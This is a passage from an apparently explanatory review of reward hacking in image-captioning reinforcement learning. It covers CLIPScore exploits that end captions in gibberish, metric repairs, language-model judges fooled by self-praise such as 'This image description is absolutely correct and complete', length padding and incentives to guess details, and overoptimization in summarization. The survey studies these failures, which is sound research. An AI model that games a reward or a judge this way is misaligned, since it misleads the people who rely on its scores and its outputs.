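The calculation no longer uses human reference captions. References cost money, and five of them can't cover every good way to describe a picture. Hessel and colleagues point out that people don't need references either, because they judge a caption by looking at the picture.

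CLIPScore also agreed with people better than the older metrics did. Its rank correlation with a set of expert ratings was 51.2 (out of 100), compared with 44.9 for SPICE and 43.9 for CIDEr, both of which used reference captions. To rule out memorisation, Hessel and colleagues also tested it on 250 of their own photographs that had never been online. Its choice of caption matched the majority of three people 86% of the time. It did poorly on news photographs, whose captions depend on names and events that the picture doesn't show.

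Their conclusion suggested using CLIPScore as a reward for reinforcement learning. That would bring captioning close to RLHF, because a neural network would compute the reward instead of a formula. But CLIP had learned only which captions go with which pictures, not which ones people prefer. Matching captions to pictures hardly requires grammar, since the word "zebra" is usually enough to find the caption of a zebra photograph among captions of other things.

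### CLIPScore as the reward

In *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on COCO with cross-entropy for 15 epochs and then with a form of SCST for 25 more, using a different reward in each run. The last row of the table adds a grammar score, explained below.

| Training | CIDEr | CLIPScore | Right picture ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
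| Human captions | – | – | 29.5% |
| Cross-entropy | 110.3 | 0.758 | 21.8% |
| CIDEr | 124.9 | 0.759 | 20.9% |
| CLIPScore | 11.2 | 0.860 | 42.5% |
| CIDEr and CLIPScore | 124.6 | 0.772 | 24.4% |
| CLIPScore and grammar score | 71.0 | 0.793 | 35.8% |

When CLIPScore was the only reward, CIDEr fell from 110.3 to 11.2. The captions usually began sensibly but ended in odd words. A caption for a view of an airport ends "outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". Captions for elephants near a tree and for a man cycling past a train both end in "motion stance ear stance". Since the same ending appears for such different pictures, it probably raises the score for many pictures without describing any of them.

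The retrieval result is harder to interpret. The right picture ranked first for 42.5% of these captions, compared with 29.5% of human ones. But the pictures were ranked by a CLIP model, which probably shared the weaknesses that the captioning model had learned to exploit. Luo and colleagues' captions had done better with a network than with people, and Cho and colleagues didn't run the retrieval test with people.

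Part of the gain is probably real. For a street scene, the model trained on an image-text score mentions a restaurant, a blue advertisement and a red brick building before its caption trails off. The model trained on CIDEr wrote only "a group of people riding bikes down a city street".

### Adding a grammar classifier

To stop the captions from falling apart, Cho and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise bad grammar. They took human captions and damaged each one in one of five ways: repeating a few words, deleting some, inserting random ones, replacing some with random ones, or shuffling the whole sentence. A small network then read CLIP's list of numbers for a caption and estimated the probability, $g(c)$, that the caption was undamaged. They trained it together with CLIP's text network and left the image network alone. The new reward was

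$$R=2\times\text{CLIPScore}+g(c).$$

A rough calculation shows why this helps. Training on CLIPScore alone had raised the score by about 0.10, which adds 0.20 to the new reward. If the odd words behind that gain lower $g$ from near 1 to near 0, that drop subtracts about 1.

CIDEr recovered to 71.0, and the correct image still ranked first for 35.8% of captions. For the street scene, the model now described people riding "their bikes on the busy street with a blue sign". Some captions were still strange, including one that described a single zebra as "standing together in the snowy ground".

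Cho and colleagues then showed Mechanical Turk workers pairs of captions for 50 pictures and asked which was better overall. Workers chose the caption from the model with the grammar score 51.0% of the time and the one from the CIDEr-trained model 30.8% of the time. The rest were ties. The preferred model scored 53.9 points lower on CIDEr. Its lead over the supervised model was much smaller, at 49.0% to 41.8%. That is 245 choices to 209 out of 500, a gap that could be due to chance. None of the more specific questions asked about fluency, and workers never saw captions from the model trained on CLIPScore alone.

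### Five metrics that agreed with people

Other metrics had the same problem as CLIPScore. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cobra Effect in Reference-Free Image Captioning Metrics*, trained captioning models on five metrics that need no reference captions and agree well with human ratings. The title refers to a story about colonial Delhi, where a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them.

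All five runs used SCST and started from a supervised model with a CIDEr score of 110.5. BLIPScore is CLIPScore with a different network in place of CLIP. The other metrics use networks trained specifically to grade captions.

| Metric used as reward | Its score before | Its score after | CIDEr after | Score on Flaws Caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMIC | 66.5 | 74.0 | 35.0 | 31.3 |
| CLIPScore | 73.5 | 77.2 | 52.6 | 55.2 |
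| BLIPScore | 45.1 | 47.0 | 68.4 | 58.4 |
| InfoMetIC | 40.3 | 46.3 | 47.5 | 31.8 |
| InfoMetIC-plus | 10.9 | 15.2 | 38.2 | 40.8 |

Each metric used as a reward rose, but CIDEr fell sharply every time. A low CIDEr score doesn't prove that a caption is bad, but Ma and colleagues read the captions and found that nearly all had become repetitive or incoherent. For an image of a dog on a rug, the model trained on BLIPScore ended its caption "with a white ball with a white ball with a white". Several of the captions they print stop mid-phrase at exactly 20 words, probably because of a length limit.

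The last column comes from Flaws Caption, a test that Ma and colleagues built. For each of 5,000 pictures, a metric scores ten captions, five written by people and five with flaws of this kind, and it passes if the caption it scores highest is a human one. Random guessing would score 50. UMIC and both versions of InfoMetIC scored lower, so they tended to rate the flawed captions above the human ones. BLIPScore and CLIPScore did best and also lowered CIDEr least when used as rewards.

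UMIC's result is the most surprising. Its developers had trained it to tell human captions from artificially damaged ones, yet it had the lowest score on Flaws Caption and caused the largest fall in CIDEr. The artificial damage evidently didn't include the flaws that the captioning model learned to produce.

### Retraining the metric on the captions that fooled it

To fix this, Ma and colleagues used the bad captions as training examples. For each of the 113,287 training pictures, they paired one human caption with one caption from a model that had been exploiting the metric. They then retrained CLIP to score the human caption higher. For comparison, they retrained another copy of CLIP on the human captions alone.

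| Version of CLIPScore | Agreement with human ratings | Score on Flaws Caption |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.5 | 55.2 |
| Retrained on human captions only | 57.4 | 56.3 |
| Retrained on human and exploiting captions | 56.3 | 96.6 |

The version in the second row agrees best with human judgments, which is how metrics are usually chosen, but it was still a badly flawed reward. For a picture of a cutting board, the model trained on it wrote "wooden" 11 times in a row. The model trained on the repaired metric wrote "a wooden cutting board with some wooden utensils".

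Measuring a metric's agreement with people can miss such a large difference because the standard tests use captions written by people or ordinary captioning models, and hardly any of those repeat a word 11 times. A metric can rank them all correctly and still give a high score to a kind of caption the tests don't include. The tests therefore leave Liu and colleagues' second criterion, that high-scoring captions are good, largely unchecked.

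Ma and colleagues had GPT-4V, a language model that accepts pictures, grade the captions for coherence, relevance and fluency. On a scale of 0 to 100, captions from the model trained on the repaired metric averaged 5.7 points higher than the supervised model's, while captions from models trained on the five original metrics averaged 14 to 23 points lower. Ma and colleagues didn't have people grade the captions. They also repaired the metric only once, so the experiment doesn't show how reliable it would remain if a captioning model trained on it for much longer.

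### Real mistakes and invented ones

*Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea. The researchers first trained two captioning models, one to exploit CLIPScore and the other to exploit PAC-S, a variant that adds cleaner captions and machine-generated examples to CLIP's training. They then retrained CLIP so that each picture matched its human caption better than it matched other pictures' captions or any of the captions from the two exploiting models, and used the retrained CLIP as the reward for a new captioning model.

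| Reward | CIDEr | Repeated words per caption |
|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy only) | 112.4 | 1.5 |
| CIDEr | 129.0 | 1.4 |
| CLIPScore | 1.1 | 11.2 |
| PAC-S | 40.7 | 5.1 |
| Self-trained reward | 81.4 | 2.6 |

Optimizing for PAC-S damaged captions much less than optimizing for CLIPScore did, so cleaner training data helps, but the captions still had phrases such as "in the background of the background area area of a country". *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Vision-and-Language Evaluation and Training* (Sarto, Moratelli and colleagues, 2024) later refined the metric and reported richer captions with fewer repetitions and grammatical errors.

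Moratelli and colleagues also tested whether the bad captions had to come from a model. They damaged human captions to imitate the faults they had seen, including early endings and repeated words, and retrained CLIP on different combinations.

| Source of the bad captions | CIDEr of the resulting captioning model |
|---|---|
| Damaged by hand-written rules | 41.2 |
| Model trained on CLIPScore | 57.3 |
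| Model trained on PAC-S | 78.9 |
| Both models | 81.4 |
| Both models and hand-written rules | 60.4 |

Retraining on the imitations alone worked about as well as using PAC-S without retraining, and adding them to the real mistakes made the result worse. This fits UMIC's failure. The captions from the PAC-S model were more useful than those from the CLIPScore model, perhaps because they were closer to normal sentences and so harder to tell from human ones. A network can learn to reject gibberish without learning much about subtler faults.

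The comparison with Cho and colleagues' grammar classifier, which was also trained on artificially damaged captions, is less one-sided. With the same type of image network, Moratelli and colleagues' self-trained reward reached a CIDEr of 72.0, against 71.0 for the classifier, but its captions repeated slightly more words. The classifier scored grammar separately, while the self-trained reward combined everything into one similarity score, so the kind of bad caption used in training isn't the only thing that matters.

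Their captions also identified pictures much more often than the CIDEr-trained model's did (47.1% against 25.7%). But they measured this with the original version of the network they had retrained as the reward. Without human judgments, it is hard to say how much of the improvement a reader would notice.

### A judge that changes during training

A fixed classifier can also miss faults that are grammatical. In *Distinctive Image Captioning*, Chaffin, Kijak and Claveau (2024) trained a captioning model with Cho and colleagues' grammar classifier, and the model overused stock phrases such as "in the background" and "in the foreground". CLIP gave these phrases high scores, and they contain no grammatical error for the classifier to penalize. The fault is visible only across many captions, because a single caption with "in the background" is fine.

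Chaffin and colleagues replaced the classifier with a discriminator, a small network that estimates whether a person or the captioning model wrote a caption. They updated it at every training step with new captions from the model. If the model starts to overuse a phrase, the phrase becomes a sign of machine writing, and the discriminator lowers the reward for it. Wang and colleagues' learned reward for visual stories had worked on the same principle.

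The discriminator reads the list of numbers that an unmodified CLIP produces for a caption, and it easily learned to recognise machine captions very accurately. CLIP's numbers therefore contain the information needed to do this, but CLIPScore, which measures the caption's similarity to the picture, depends little on that information.

| Training | CIDEr | Right picture ranked first | Overlap between captions |
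|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 109.0 | 17.1% | 70.5 |
| CLIP similarity and fixed grammar classifier | 41.2 | 31.8% | 80.7 |
| CLIP similarity and discriminator | 46.2 | 34.7% | 68.9 |
| Discriminator and stricter baseline | 76.1 | 35.2% | 58.0 |
| The same, plus human captions as samples | 86.2 | 33.8% | 57.6 |

The overlap in the last column is the BLEU score of the model's captions against one another, so a lower number means more variety. Replacing the fixed classifier with the discriminator improved all three measures, with the clearest improvement in variety. The gain in CIDEr was small, and most of the recovery came from two further changes.

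One was the stricter baseline. A sampled caption had to match its picture better than the best competing caption in the batch did, and better than it matched similar pictures, instead of only beating the greedy caption. Chaffin and colleagues note that this lowers the similarity part of the reward, which gives the discriminator more influence.

The other change was to treat human captions as if the model had sampled them. The model receives a reward for each one and raises its probability accordingly, so it learns most from the human captions that fit their pictures best. When a well-written but generic caption gets a negative reward, the update makes it less likely without showing the model what to write instead. After enough of these updates, the model can start writing ungrammatical captions. Human captions help prevent this by giving it good sentences to learn from, including words it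 would rarely sample itself.

Even so, the final model scored 22.8 points lower on CIDEr than the supervised one. Some of that drop may come from accurate details that the references lacked, as it did for Honda and colleagues' fine-tuned models. Chaffin and colleagues didn't collect the human ratings needed to test this, and a CLIP model again ranked the pictures.

### Where a learned reward helped

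*L-CLIPScore* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports the same failure with a version of CLIP compressed to about a third of its size. The smaller version agreed with human ratings about as well as the original (51.6 against 51.2). But when it was the only reward, the captioning model repeated words and scored 47.2 on CIDEr, compared with 114.5 for a model trained on CIDEr.

Mixing the two rewards avoided the collapse. With 70% of the weight on L-CLIPScore and 30% on CIDEr, the model scored 116.7 on CIDEr and 78.0 on L-CLIPScore, compared with 76.3 on L-CLIPScore for the model trained on CIDEr alone. Other mixtures gave similar results, and the captions collapsed only when the reward left out CIDEr.

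A small amount of CIDEr may be enough because it varies much more from caption to caption than L-CLIPScore does. Suppose two samples for a picture differ by 0.50 on CIDEr (50 points on the usual scale) and by 0.05 on L-CLIPScore. With the weights above, CIDEr contributes 0.15 to the difference in reward and L-CLIPScore only 0.035. The advantage in SCST depends on such differences, so CIDEr would still determine most updates. This would also explain why adding CLIPScore to CIDEr in Cho and colleagues' experiment left CIDEr almost unchanged and raised retrieval only from 20.9% to 24.4%.

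*Revisiting Image Captioning Training Paradigm via Direct CLIP-based Optimization* (Moratelli, Caffagni and colleagues, 2024) takes another approach, training the captioning model to tell better candidate captions from worse ones, as rated by a learned evaluator. Its captions were more detailed than those of competing methods in both human and automatic evaluations.

The clearest success came from a model trained without paired pictures and captions. In *Multimodal Knowledge Alignment with Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Chung and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-2, a text-only language model, on the text of COCO captions and then froze it. They used reinforcement learning to train only a small network that converts CLIP's encoding of a picture into ten vectors, which GPT-2 processes as if they were words. The reward was CLIP's similarity score between the picture and the generated text.

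Yu and colleagues expected reward hacking, so they added a KL penalty to keep the output close to that of a text-only GPT-2, a reward for text to which GPT-2 assigned high probability, and a penalty for repetition. The model reached a CIDEr of 78.2, compared with 63.6 for the best earlier method that used no paired captions. When they then trained the small network on paired captions, CIDEr reached 103.1, compared with 94.4 for a similar model that started from scratch.

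CLIP's similarity was useful here because CLIP had learned how pictures relate to words, which the model had not yet done. GPT-2 could already write sentences, and the frozen parameters and the penalties made that ability hard to lose. Cho et al. and Ma et al. began with captioning models that could already describe pictures, so CLIP had less to add. Their plain CLIPScore runs also had no reward term to protect grammar.

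## What happens when language models grade the captions?

The captioning models of 2025 and 2026 are vision-language models, which are large language models that also accept pictures. Their captions can run to hundreds of words. Developers often use these captions to train other models, which need to learn about signs, charts and small objects as well as the main subject. CIDEr is of little use for captions this long, so the reward now usually comes from another language model. GRPO has also largely replaced SCST as the training method.

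Broken endings such as "with a" are no longer among the reported faults, and the newer exploits consist mostly of complete sentences. These models could already write fluent paragraphs before reinforcement learning, and the new rewards give fragments no credit because they don't answer a question or state a fact.

### Asking for a grade

The simplest way to compute a reward is to show a language model the caption and ask for a score. *CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two judges. The captioning model, Alibaba's three-billion-parameter vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-3B, learned to exploit both.

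One judge, UnifiedReward, had been trained on many short captions written for image generators, so it scored short captions higher. The captions shrank during training until the model wrote only ":description". The other judge was Qwen2.5-VL-3B itself, which scored long captions higher. The model trained on its scores wrote long passages that had little to do with the picture, including repeated claims that the caption was high quality.

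*RubiCap* (Huang, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) found the same self-praise with a larger judge, which scored each caption from 0 to 10 against a reference. For most test pictures, the smaller captioning models ended up writing sentences such as "This image description is absolutely correct and complete." When GPT-4.1 compared captions in pairs, it preferred the trained three-billion-parameter model's caption to the untrained model's only 7.8% of the time.

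This exploit is new because self-praise couldn't raise a caption's CIDEr or CLIPScore results, although odd words could. A language model reads the praise as part of the text it is grading, and this evidently raised the grade. Huang and colleagues blame the vagueness of the task, since an overall impression of quality can improve for reasons unrelated to the picture. In the alternatives, the grading model therefore answers narrower questions.

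### Testing what a caption conveys

CapRL rewards a caption for the information that a reader could get from it:

1. Before training, a large vision-language model writes five multiple-choice questions about each picture.
2. A smaller one tries every question with and without the picture. The program keeps a question only if the model usually answers correctly with the picture and usually fails without it. About 75,000 pictures remain.
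3. During training, the captioning model writes several captions for a picture without seeing the questions.
4. A text-only language model answers the questions from each caption alone. The program shuffles the answer options each time, because the model tends to favour some positions.
5. The share of correct answers is the caption's reward.

Self-praise in a caption doesn't help the text-only model answer what colour the frisbee is, so it should earn no reward. The filter in step 2 matters because any caption would earn a reward on a question that gives away its own answer. When Xing and colleagues trained on questions that had failed the filter, the results were 1.1 points worse on average.

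They evaluated the captions with Prism, a test in which a text-only model answers benchmark questions from the caption.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Average accuracy on Prism |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.9% |
| UnifiedReward as judge | 38.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B as judge | 42.5% |
| CapRL | 48.3% |

On Prism, CapRL matched a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family. But Prism works almost exactly like the reward, so a model that had overoptimized the reward could also do well on it. In a second, more independent test, Xing and colleagues trained new vision-language models on about a million pictures from an existing dataset, once with the original captions and once with CapRL's. CapRL's captions raised the average over 12 benchmarks from 57.1 to 59.9. All these results come from benchmarks and model judges, not from people reading the captions.

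The reward has no penalty for extra sentences or for false details that no question asks about. It also encourages guessing. If a question has four options and the caption leaves out the relevant detail, the text-only model has to guess and is right a quarter of the time. If the caption includes a guess at the detail, the answer is right as often as that guess is, so any guess with more than a 25% chance of being right raises the expected reward. In the CIDEr-D example of the dog on the couch, a guess had to be right about 55% of the time to do so.

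Later papers found signs of both problems. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, found that CapRL's captions were about three times as long as its starting model's. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CCCaption*, had a model check captions claim by claim. CapRL scored 66.9 for correctness, against 67.8 for its starting model. The drop is small, but it appeared in seven of the nine datasets. Tang, Wang and colleagues also show a training run in which the reward kept rising while correctness fell markedly in the later stages, as one would expect from overoptimization.

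Captions also still contained self-praise. Huang and colleagues found that CapRL often added a sentence promising to provide "a pure text model with sufficient information to answer any related questions". This sentence describes the goal of the reward more than the picture, but the reward does not penalize it.

Two studies disagree about whether CapRL's captions are better overall. Both used CapArena, a benchmark in which a language model compares captions in pairs and a higher score means more wins. Ye and colleagues found that CapRL lowered the score from −34.0 to −50.6. Tang and colleagues, who used Qwen3-VL-32B as the judge, found that it raised the score from −6.9 to 17.6. Both groups compared the same two models, so the disagreement comes from a difference in the judge or some other detail of the test, and a CapArena result from a single judge is weak evidence.

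### Checking written criteria

RubiCap keeps the judge but gives it a checklist for each picture. Five vision-language models describe the picture, and Gemini 2.5 Pro compares their captions with one from the model in training. Gemini treats a detail as accurate if at least three of the five models mention it. For each important detail that the model in training missed or got wrong, Gemini writes a pass-or-fail criterion. One criterion is whether the caption mentions the words "24 CARROT CAKE" on a cake.

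Minor criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 2 and critical ones 3. The reward is the weight of the criteria that the caption passes, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. With one criterion of each kind, a caption that fails only the important one gets 4/6, or 0.67. Saying that the description is complete doesn't raise the reward, because no criterion covers that.

With GPT-4.1 as the judge, captions from the seven-billion-parameter RubiCap model beat those of its starting model in 70.8% of comparisons on one dataset and 64.4% on another. Huang and colleagues also recruited experts, who ranked RubiCap above all the other systems in the comparison, so the evidence for RubiCap doesn't come only from model judges.

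Length doesn't explain the gain, because RubiCap's captions still contained the answers to more questions than the starting models' captions when Huang and colleagues limited captions to 100 words. But the smaller, three-billion-parameter version may have gained little. In Ye and colleagues' tests, its CapArena score improved only from −34.0 to −29.5, and its score for correct and complete facts fell from 43.3 to 43.0.

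The judge that applies the checklist during training is a text-only model, so it can't detect a false detail unless one of the criteria covers it.

### Rewarding truth separately

CCCaption adds a direct check of the caption against the picture. Its completeness reward resembles CapRL's, but four models write the questions, so that no single model's tendencies determine what gets asked. For the correctness reward, a program splits the caption into short claims, and a vision-language model scores how well the picture supports each one. The final reward is a weighted average of the two.

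Tang and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter model with each reward alone and with both. The table shows how many questions the captions answered and how accurate their claims were, for pictures of charts and pictures that contain text.

| Reward | Charts: questions answered | Charts: correctness | Text: questions answered | Text: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 71.0 | 64.5 | 50.2 | 82.3 |
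| Completeness only | 74.6 | 65.8 | 47.9 | 81.9 |
| Correctness only | 71.6 | 68.1 | 40.5 | 83.6 |
| Both | 75.1 | 66.7 | 55.3 | 83.1 |

Training on the correctness reward alone made the captions much less informative on pictures with text, probably because leaving out details is the safest way to avoid mistakes. Using both rewards improved all four numbers. Across nine datasets, though, correctness rose only from 70.2 to 70.6, so the correctness reward mostly kept hallucination from growing as the captions became more informative. Only models judged the results, and the correctness reward checks at most five claims per caption. The model that checks them is the one the captioning model started from, so the two probably share many mistakes.

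*VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a reference caption to decide what to check in the picture. A vision-language model receives the picture, the reference and the new caption. It lists facts that the new caption omits and statements that contradict the reference, then checks each one against the picture. If the reference is wrong, the new caption is not penalised. The model then scores correctness, completeness and text quality, each from 0 to 10. The text-quality score penalises self-assessment such as "all elements have been described".

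This check catches an error only where the reference mentions the same detail. If a picture has $N$ details, the reference covers $m$ of them and the new caption gets $e$ of them wrong, the chance that all the errors escape is

$$\prod_{j=0}^{e-1}\frac{N-m-j}{N-j}.$$

If an image has 100 details, the reference covers 20 of them and the caption has five errors, the chance that the check catches none of the errors is 32%, and on average it catches one. It would catch more with a more detailed reference, but fewer errors are always better whatever the reference contains. CIDEr, by contrast, gives its highest score to a copy of the references. The 32% and the average of one both assume that errors fall on details at random. Captioning models probably make more mistakes about small background details, which references also tend to leave out, so the real check may catch fewer.

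The research on CIDEr never tested a reward that directly penalised invented objects, but VCap includes an experiment close to that. Lu and colleagues trained the same eight-billion-parameter model with and without the correctness score. On a benchmark that uses models to check facts, the starting model scored 76.3 for factuality, the model trained without the correctness score 76.0, and the model trained with the full reward 81.5. A second version, trained on references written by the improved model, reached 86.4. Reinforcement learning can therefore reduce hallucination, at least as measured by other models, if the reward penalises it.

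### Too long or too short

Captioning models still pad their captions when language models grade them, but the padding is different. CIDEr-D's length penalty encouraged models to add "with a" to short captions. In long captions, models add further details, lists and commentary. The opposite exploit, shortening captions, also exists.

Ye and colleagues explain both in terms of precision and recall. A model can raise recall by writing more, which covers more of the reference's facts, and can raise precision by including only details it is likely to get right. BalCapRL checks precision against the picture and rewards both measures, along with a linguistic score for clarity, fluency and coherence.

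The program uses caption length as a gate on the linguistic score. A caption keeps that score if it is between half and twice as long as the reference, and otherwise the score becomes zero. With a reference of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), the limits are 100 and 400 tokens. Within the limits, length has no direct effect on the reward, so the model can explore. Training with a penalty that grew steadily outside this range produced captions less than half as long as training with the gate did.

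The table shows the results when Ye and colleagues changed the limits. DCScore measures how correct and complete a caption's facts are, and CaptionQA measures how many questions can be answered from the caption.

| Accepted length relative to reference | Average length | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 131 | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 |
| No limits | 81 | 39.0 | 71.6 | −32.5 |
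| Up to 3 times | 80 | 39.4 | 71.4 | −31.0 |
| 0.5 to 1 times | 121 | 46.1 | 74.0 | −17.7 |
| 0.5 to 2 times | 203 | 52.0 | 75.3 | −19.0 |
| 0.5 to 3 times | 313 | 54.0 | 75.9 | −62.7 |
| 0.5 to 5 times | 355 | 54.8 | 75.5 | −72.0 |

Without a lower limit on length, captions shrank well below the starting model's length, even when there was an upper limit and the reward included recall. With a lower limit, a looser upper limit generally produced longer captions. Raising the upper limit from 2 to 3 slightly improved DCScore and CaptionQA, but the CapArena score fell sharply, so anyone who looked only at the first two would have chosen the longer captions. Small differences on CapArena mean little, because the paper reports both −12 and −19 for what appears to be the same model.

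Removing the linguistic score had a similar effect. Average length reached 375, DCScore and CaptionQA rose a little, and CapArena fell to −51.0. Because the gate acts only through the linguistic score, removing the score also removed the length limits, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

How the program combines the rewards also mattered. Standard GRPO adds them up and compares the totals within a group of captions. BalCapRL divides each reward's deviation from the group average by that reward's spread before adding them, so that the reward that varies most doesn't dominate the updates. Without this step, the model did worse on all three benchmarks than it had before training.

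The final three-billion-parameter model scored higher than its starting model on DCScore (50.8 against 43.3), CaptionQA (75.0 against 70.0) and CapArena (−3.8 against −34.0). All these scores come from model judges.

VCap's captions are far longer. Its text-quality score includes conciseness, but that score has a weight of only 0.01. Lu and colleagues compared the captions with those of four larger models on 500 pictures. A language model flagged possible omissions and false statements, and human annotators confirmed or rejected them.

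| Model | Average words | Confirmed omissions | Confirmed false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCap | 1,511 | 4,137 | 494 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 497 | 4,289 | 442 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 446 | 6,964 | 576 |
| GPT-5.4 | 372 | 7,997 | 996 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 351 | 9,749 | 593 |

VCap's captions had the best average rank and about one confirmed false statement per picture, which is few for 1,500 words. But a much longer caption will usually omit less, and Seed 2.0 Pro had nearly as few omissions with a third of the words. The annotators also only counted problems and didn't say which caption they would rather read.

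The same study found that VCap's reward agreed with the human rankings on 61.1% of caption pairs. Lu and colleagues compare this with 50% for random choices, but they counted ties as agreement, so the true chance level should be somewhat higher.

### Where long captions go wrong

A single score for a whole caption doesn't show where its faults are. In *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) split detailed human captions of 198 pictures into separate claims. A language model then marked each claim as supported, contradicted or missing in captions from six vision-language models, and identified the relevant words. A sentence that neither supported nor contradicted any claim counted as generic. The shares below are averages across the six models, with extra weight given to visual details and relations between objects.

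| Part of the caption | Supported | Contradicted | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 53% | 37% | 10% |
| Second quarter | 45% | 47% | 7% |
| Third quarter | 43% | 47% | 10% |
| Last quarter | 33% | 39% | 28% |

Hallucination peaks in the middle of a caption, where the models move from the main subject to finer details. Near the end, they more often make vague remarks, such as calling the atmosphere calm and pleasant. In COCO captions, invented objects tended to come late, but those captions were too short for closing remarks.

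Human checks mostly support the measurements. Two volunteers confirmed that 139 of the 150 contradicted sentences they checked conflicted with the picture. Generic sentences can include correct details that the reference lacks, but 88% of the ones the volunteers checked from the last quarters of one model's captions were filler.

Models can also exploit a reward by writing filler. BalCapRL counts a statement as correct only if it refers to something a person could point to in the picture. Without this rule, the model described a photograph of three stone blocks as "a testament to the power of appreciation for the natural world". Such remarks are fluent and hard to call false, so they can score well on both language and correctness. Removing the rule lowered the CaptionQA score from 75.0 to 63.5.

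Hu and colleagues used their findings to design a training reward called PAGER. A caption gains one point for each supported claim and loses half a point for each contradicted one, multiplied by the claim's weight. PAGER adds a bonus of 0.3 for supported fine details in the middle of the caption and penalizes generic sentences in the last quarter. It also sets a length budget of 512 characters plus 100 for each claim in the reference, beyond which a penalty grows slowly. The researchers added the budget because rewarding coverage alone led the model to repeat or reword details with high weights. A fixed limit then cut too much from captions of complicated pictures.

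| Share of sentences | Before PAGER | After PAGER |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted, middle half | 42% | 35% |
| Contradicted, last quarter | 30% | 24% |
| Generic, last quarter | 41% | 33% |
| Supported, last quarter | 29% | 44% |

Treating the middle and the end separately helped. When Hu and colleagues instead gave details more weight the later they appeared, generic sentences in the last quarter fell to 31%, but contradicted ones rose to 29% as the model replaced some of the generic sentences with made-up details.

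Hallucination is the old fault that has persisted most clearly. Even after PAGER, about a third of the sentences in the middle of a caption contradict the reference, and the reward may be part of the reason. Ignoring length, guessing about a detail in the reference raises the expected reward if the guess has more than a one-in-three chance of being right, because a correct claim adds twice as much as a wrong one subtracts. The bonus for fine details in the middle lowers that threshold to 28%. A harsher penalty would discourage such guesses, though CCCaption's results suggest that it could also make captions less informative.

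PAGER's captions also still contain some self-assessment. Its description of an arcade machine ends with "All visible text is legible and transcribed as shown."

People did prefer PAGER's captions to those of two other trained models. Five volunteers, who were friends and acquaintances of the researchers, ranked three captions for each of 100 pictures without knowing which model had written them. They put PAGER first 77.8% of the time, a model trained with CapRL's method 18.2%, and a supervised model 4.0%. The study left out the starting model, so it doesn't show how much PAGER's training improved the captions in the volunteers' judgment.

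## How is overoptimization measured when the reward is learned from people?

Most captioning experiments compare a model before and after reinforcement learning. This comparison can show that the score rose while quality did not, but not when quality stopped rising with the score. To find that point, researchers need to optimize a series of models more and more strongly for the same reward and measure each model's quality independently of that reward. Stiennon and colleagues did this with models that summarize Reddit posts, using people to judge the quality of the summaries.

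### Summaries past the peak

Stiennon and colleagues varied the KL penalty to get different strengths of optimization, since a smaller penalty lets a policy move further from its starting model. They trained the policies against an early version of their reward model, and raters compared each policy's summaries with those the posts' authors had written.

Light optimization made people like the summaries more. With stronger optimization, people liked them less, although the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

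The summaries from the far end of the series are strange. One describes a man who would like to learn gymnastics as a "28yo dude" who "stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", and another describes a landlord who "stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair". All eight printed examples include the phrase "negatively effecting", an insult and the word "pls", usually in a plea for help at the end. They still convey the gist of each post, but in the same style whatever the subject. Captioning models trained on CLIPScore had shown a similar pattern, ending captions of unrelated pictures with the same odd words.

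A separate test suggests that the overoptimized policy's pleas for help came from a bias in its reward model. The researchers added "What should I do?" to human summaries of posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the altered summary higher than the original about 66% of the time. The policy had trained on an earlier model of that size, which may well have had the same bias. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the altered summary higher only about 25% of the time.

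This policy's KL divergence from the starting model was 250 nats (natural-log units). For a summary of 48 tokens, the task's intended limit, that is 5.2 nats per token, so a typical token was about 180 times as probable under the trained policy as under the starting model.

### The same test with ROUGE

Stiennon and colleagues also compared their reward models with ROUGE, a word-matching score for summaries. They used best-of-n sampling, which needs no further training. The supervised model writes n summaries of a post, and a program keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n means stronger optimization, and they tested values up to 2,048.

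Summaries chosen by ROUGE peaked in quality at a smaller n than summaries chosen by any of three reward models. Their quality also peaked much lower and then fell faster. ROUGE did badly even though it scores a summary by its overlap with the human summary of the same post, which the reward models didn't have.

ROUGE was also less useful for judging summaries once training on human feedback had improved them. The table shows how often three judges agreed with a rater about which of two summaries from the same 6.7-billion-parameter model was better.

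| Judge | Supervised model's summaries | Human-feedback model's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Another rater | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| Reward model | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% |

Agreement fell for all three, perhaps because the second model's summaries were more alike in quality. ROUGE was no longer better than guessing, which would give 50% agreement, but the reward model still agreed with raters about as often as they agreed with one another.

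### A large model in place of people

Human ratings are too expensive to collect at hundreds of points along a curve. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the raters with a large reward model, which they called the gold reward model. Its score counts as the truth by definition. The experiment runs as follows:

1. The gold model, which has six billion parameters and had itself learned from human comparisons, picks the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs.
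2. Smaller reward models, the proxies, learn to predict those choices. They have between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
3. Reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling optimizes a policy's answers for a proxy's score.
4. The gold model scores the answers at many points along the way.

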